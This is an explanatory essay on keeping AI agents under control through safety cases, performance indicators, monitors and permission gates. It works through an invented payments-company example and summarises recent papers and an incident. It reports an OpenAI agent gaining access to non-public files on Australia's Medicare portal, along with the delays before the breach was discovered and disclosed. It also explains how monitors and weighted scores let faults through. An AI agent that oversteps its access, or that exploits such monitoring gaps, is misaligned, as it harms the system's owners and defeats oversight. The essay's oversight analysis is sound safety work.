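More indicators are not always better. *Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that a badly chosen indicator draws attention away from what matters for safety, and that small and medium-sized companies may need very few. If the payments company praised staff for keeping the number of alerts low, somebody would probably make the monitor less sensitive.

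### When the detection rate falls to 88%

In June the monitor catches 95 of 100 seeded faults, and in July it catches 88. If its true catch rate were still 95%, a result this low would occur in about one month in 230. July's result is below the threshold of 90, so the finance director cuts the payment limit to 2,500 euros the same day.

At 88%, about 1.35 wrong payments a month reach the bank, which is more than the managers accepted. These could cost up to 6,700 euros a month under the old limit and about 3,400 under the new one, not counting any that clerks approve by mistake. The lower limit reduces the possible loss while staff look for the cause, but it doesn't make the claim true again.

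If 8% of payments are between 2,500 and 5,000 euros, the cut also gives clerks 800 more approval requests a month, or about 40 per working day. They may start approving requests without checking them, so the company should include some faulty payments among the requests and count how many the clerks refuse.

Staff sort the 12 misses by kind and date. Nine are forged invoices, all from after 9 July. The audit record lists the version of the monitor's model used for each check and shows that the vendor replaced the model that day. The company switches back to the old version and runs it over every payment since 9 July. It may find wrong payments whose hold has already ended, but staff can at least warn the suppliers and ask for the money back.

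To restore the limit, the company needs evidence that the monitor catches at least about 91.5% of wrong payments, the rate at which an average of one a month gets through. Catching 95 of 100 new faults would not be enough, because the 95% lower confidence bound would be just below 90%. If the monitor catches 285 of 300 again, the bound is 92.4% and the limit can go back to 5,000 euros. The company also adds an unwritten assumption to the safety case, that the vendor doesn't change the model without notice, and checks the version number daily.

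### Safety cases that update themselves

Ratiu and colleagues credit Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a safety case that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. AI researchers have taken up the idea only recently. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a research question.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes building the safety case automatically as part of software release. Each test result becomes a machine-readable statement that gives the property tested, the value measured, the conditions and a hash of the exact version tested. Rules combine the statements about the parts into statements about the whole system. If these don't satisfy a policy set in advance, the software blocks the release without waiting for a person to decide. Zhao demonstrated this with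 a prototype and one case study of a system that looks up documents before it answers.

Other proposals tie an agent's permissions directly to the evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reducing an agent's permissions when the evidence for them no longer applies and restoring them when it applies again. For example, the monitor's June test result is still genuine in late July, but it no longer applies because the company tested a different model.

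In Shajari's method, each change in permissions gets a new version number, and the system rejects any waiting action approved under an old version. On the day the payments company cuts the limit, about 60 payments are in the hold, and perhaps five are above 2,500 euros. The payment service would refuse to release those five until a person approved them. Shajari tested the method only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and does not claim that it would work equally well elsewhere.

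In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that a good overall score should not be enough to let an agent act. For example, a payment system might add up the weights of three warning signs (0.45 for an unfamiliar account, 0.30 for an unusual amount and 0.25 for a missing approval) and block any payment that scores 0.6 or more. A payment with an unusual amount and no approval would score 0.55 and go through. Zabolotnii replaces the sum with mandatory gates, such as current information, complete evidence and an available reviewer. If any gate fails or its result is unknown, the action can't go ahead, however good the other results are. An approval lapses if the rules, the software or the proposed action changes before the agent acts.

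In the tests, a score with the weights and threshold from a vendor's published example let through most of the faulty actions it should have blocked. Once tuned in hindsight, the score made the same decisions as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warning signs, the two methods always agree if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, since any one sign is then enough to block the action. The gates' advantage therefore comes from letting any single warning sign block an action, which a carefully set score can also do.

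A second set of cases, written by an AI model that had not seen the gates, was harder, and the gates let through about a quarter of the faults they were supposed to cover. In another test, a separately written program with the same policy and memory of past approvals did as well as Zabolotnii's. All the cases were artificial and concerned software development, so they don't show that the method makes any deployed agent safer. Zabolotnii also acknowledges that blocking whenever something is unknown can cause harm by delaying action.

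### Fresh data and a broken argument

A case that updates itself may look sound because its numbers are new, even though its reasoning is wrong. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the combined system gets the lower score, 0.6. If the payments company used that rule for its original chain, with rates of 95% for the monitor and 90% for the staff, it would report that the chain stops 90% of wrong payments instead of 85.5%. Zhao lets engineers define other rules, so this would be the company's mistake, but the error would recur each time new test results updated the case.

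The argument may also omit something altogether. If the company gives the agent a refund tool but never seeds a faulty refund, all five indicators can look good while the company loses money through refunds. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Zabolotnii similarly concludes that no decision rule can make up for a missing detector. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence, in which case fresh data isn't necessarily independent.

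But maintaining the case by hand may be worse. *Accountable partial understanding* also observes that AI systems can change too fast for people to keep up, and according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), writing and maintaining such cases manually can take several months. By then the payments agent might be two model versions further on. Errors are just as hard to see in a case that describes a system no longer in use as in an automatic one.

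Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If wrong payments reach the bank and none of the leading indicators has crossed its threshold, the argument has a gap, and staff should look for a new hazard instead of rerunning the old tests. If an indicator crosses its threshold again after a correction, the correction didn't work. The researchers have not yet validated these checks. The first check also works only after a loss, which the payments company can afford at 5,000 euros but not at 300,000.

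*LLMs as Judges* uses language models to review the arguments, but says it is crucial to keep a person involved. It would be sensible to automate the tests, the dates and the cuts in permission, and to require a person's signature for any change to the claims or the reasoning that connects them. The objection is strong against Zhao's proposal to remove people from approval, but much weaker against automatic restrictions. A mistaken restriction delays payments, which is less serious than the theft that a mistaken approval may allow.

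### From a record to a changed claim

Incidents test whether a company learns from its records. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal did limited damage, and investigators found no sign that OpenAI's agent had reached anyone's medical records. The dates are more troubling. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of them from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

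- 18 June (already 19 June in Australia): the agent gains access to non-public files.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, after a review of billions of past runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
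- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the incident and at least another 29 to give notice. The two delays had different causes. During the first, the evidence existed, but nobody looked for it until OpenAI began its review after the Hugging Face breach in July. Reviewing old activity is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on its wider review.

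OpenAI already knew during the second period, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay, and a reporting deadline like the EU's would cover only the second because it starts when a company becomes aware of an incident.

The agency had not noticed the breach either, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

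OpenAI and the Australian government have both announced corrections. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider requiring companies to report AI security incidents within a fixed time, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which cites The Guardian.

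The payments company can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a supplier complains on 3 June that it hasn't received 4,600 euros due on 12 May. The audit record shows that the monitor flagged the payment and that a clerk phoned the number on file, as the reviewers required, before clearing it. But a week earlier, a fraudster had persuaded the purchasing department to change that number, so the clerk spoke to the fraudster.

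The incident report should state when the event happened, when it was discovered and when the supplier was told, and name the claim that failed. In this case, the failed claim was that a call to the number on file confirms an account. The monitor worked, so more seeded faults of the old kinds would not have revealed the problem. The company now has clerks call only numbers that have been on file for at least 90 days. It rewrites the claim to include that condition and tests it with hidden faults in which both the account and the phone number have recently changed.

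Staff should also search the record for other payments they cleared after calling a recently changed number. The company then adds a claim to the safety case that it tells the supplier and the bank within one working day of suspecting a wrong payment, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Kwon drew the same lesson from the Medicare case: "it is better to inform, even with partial information".
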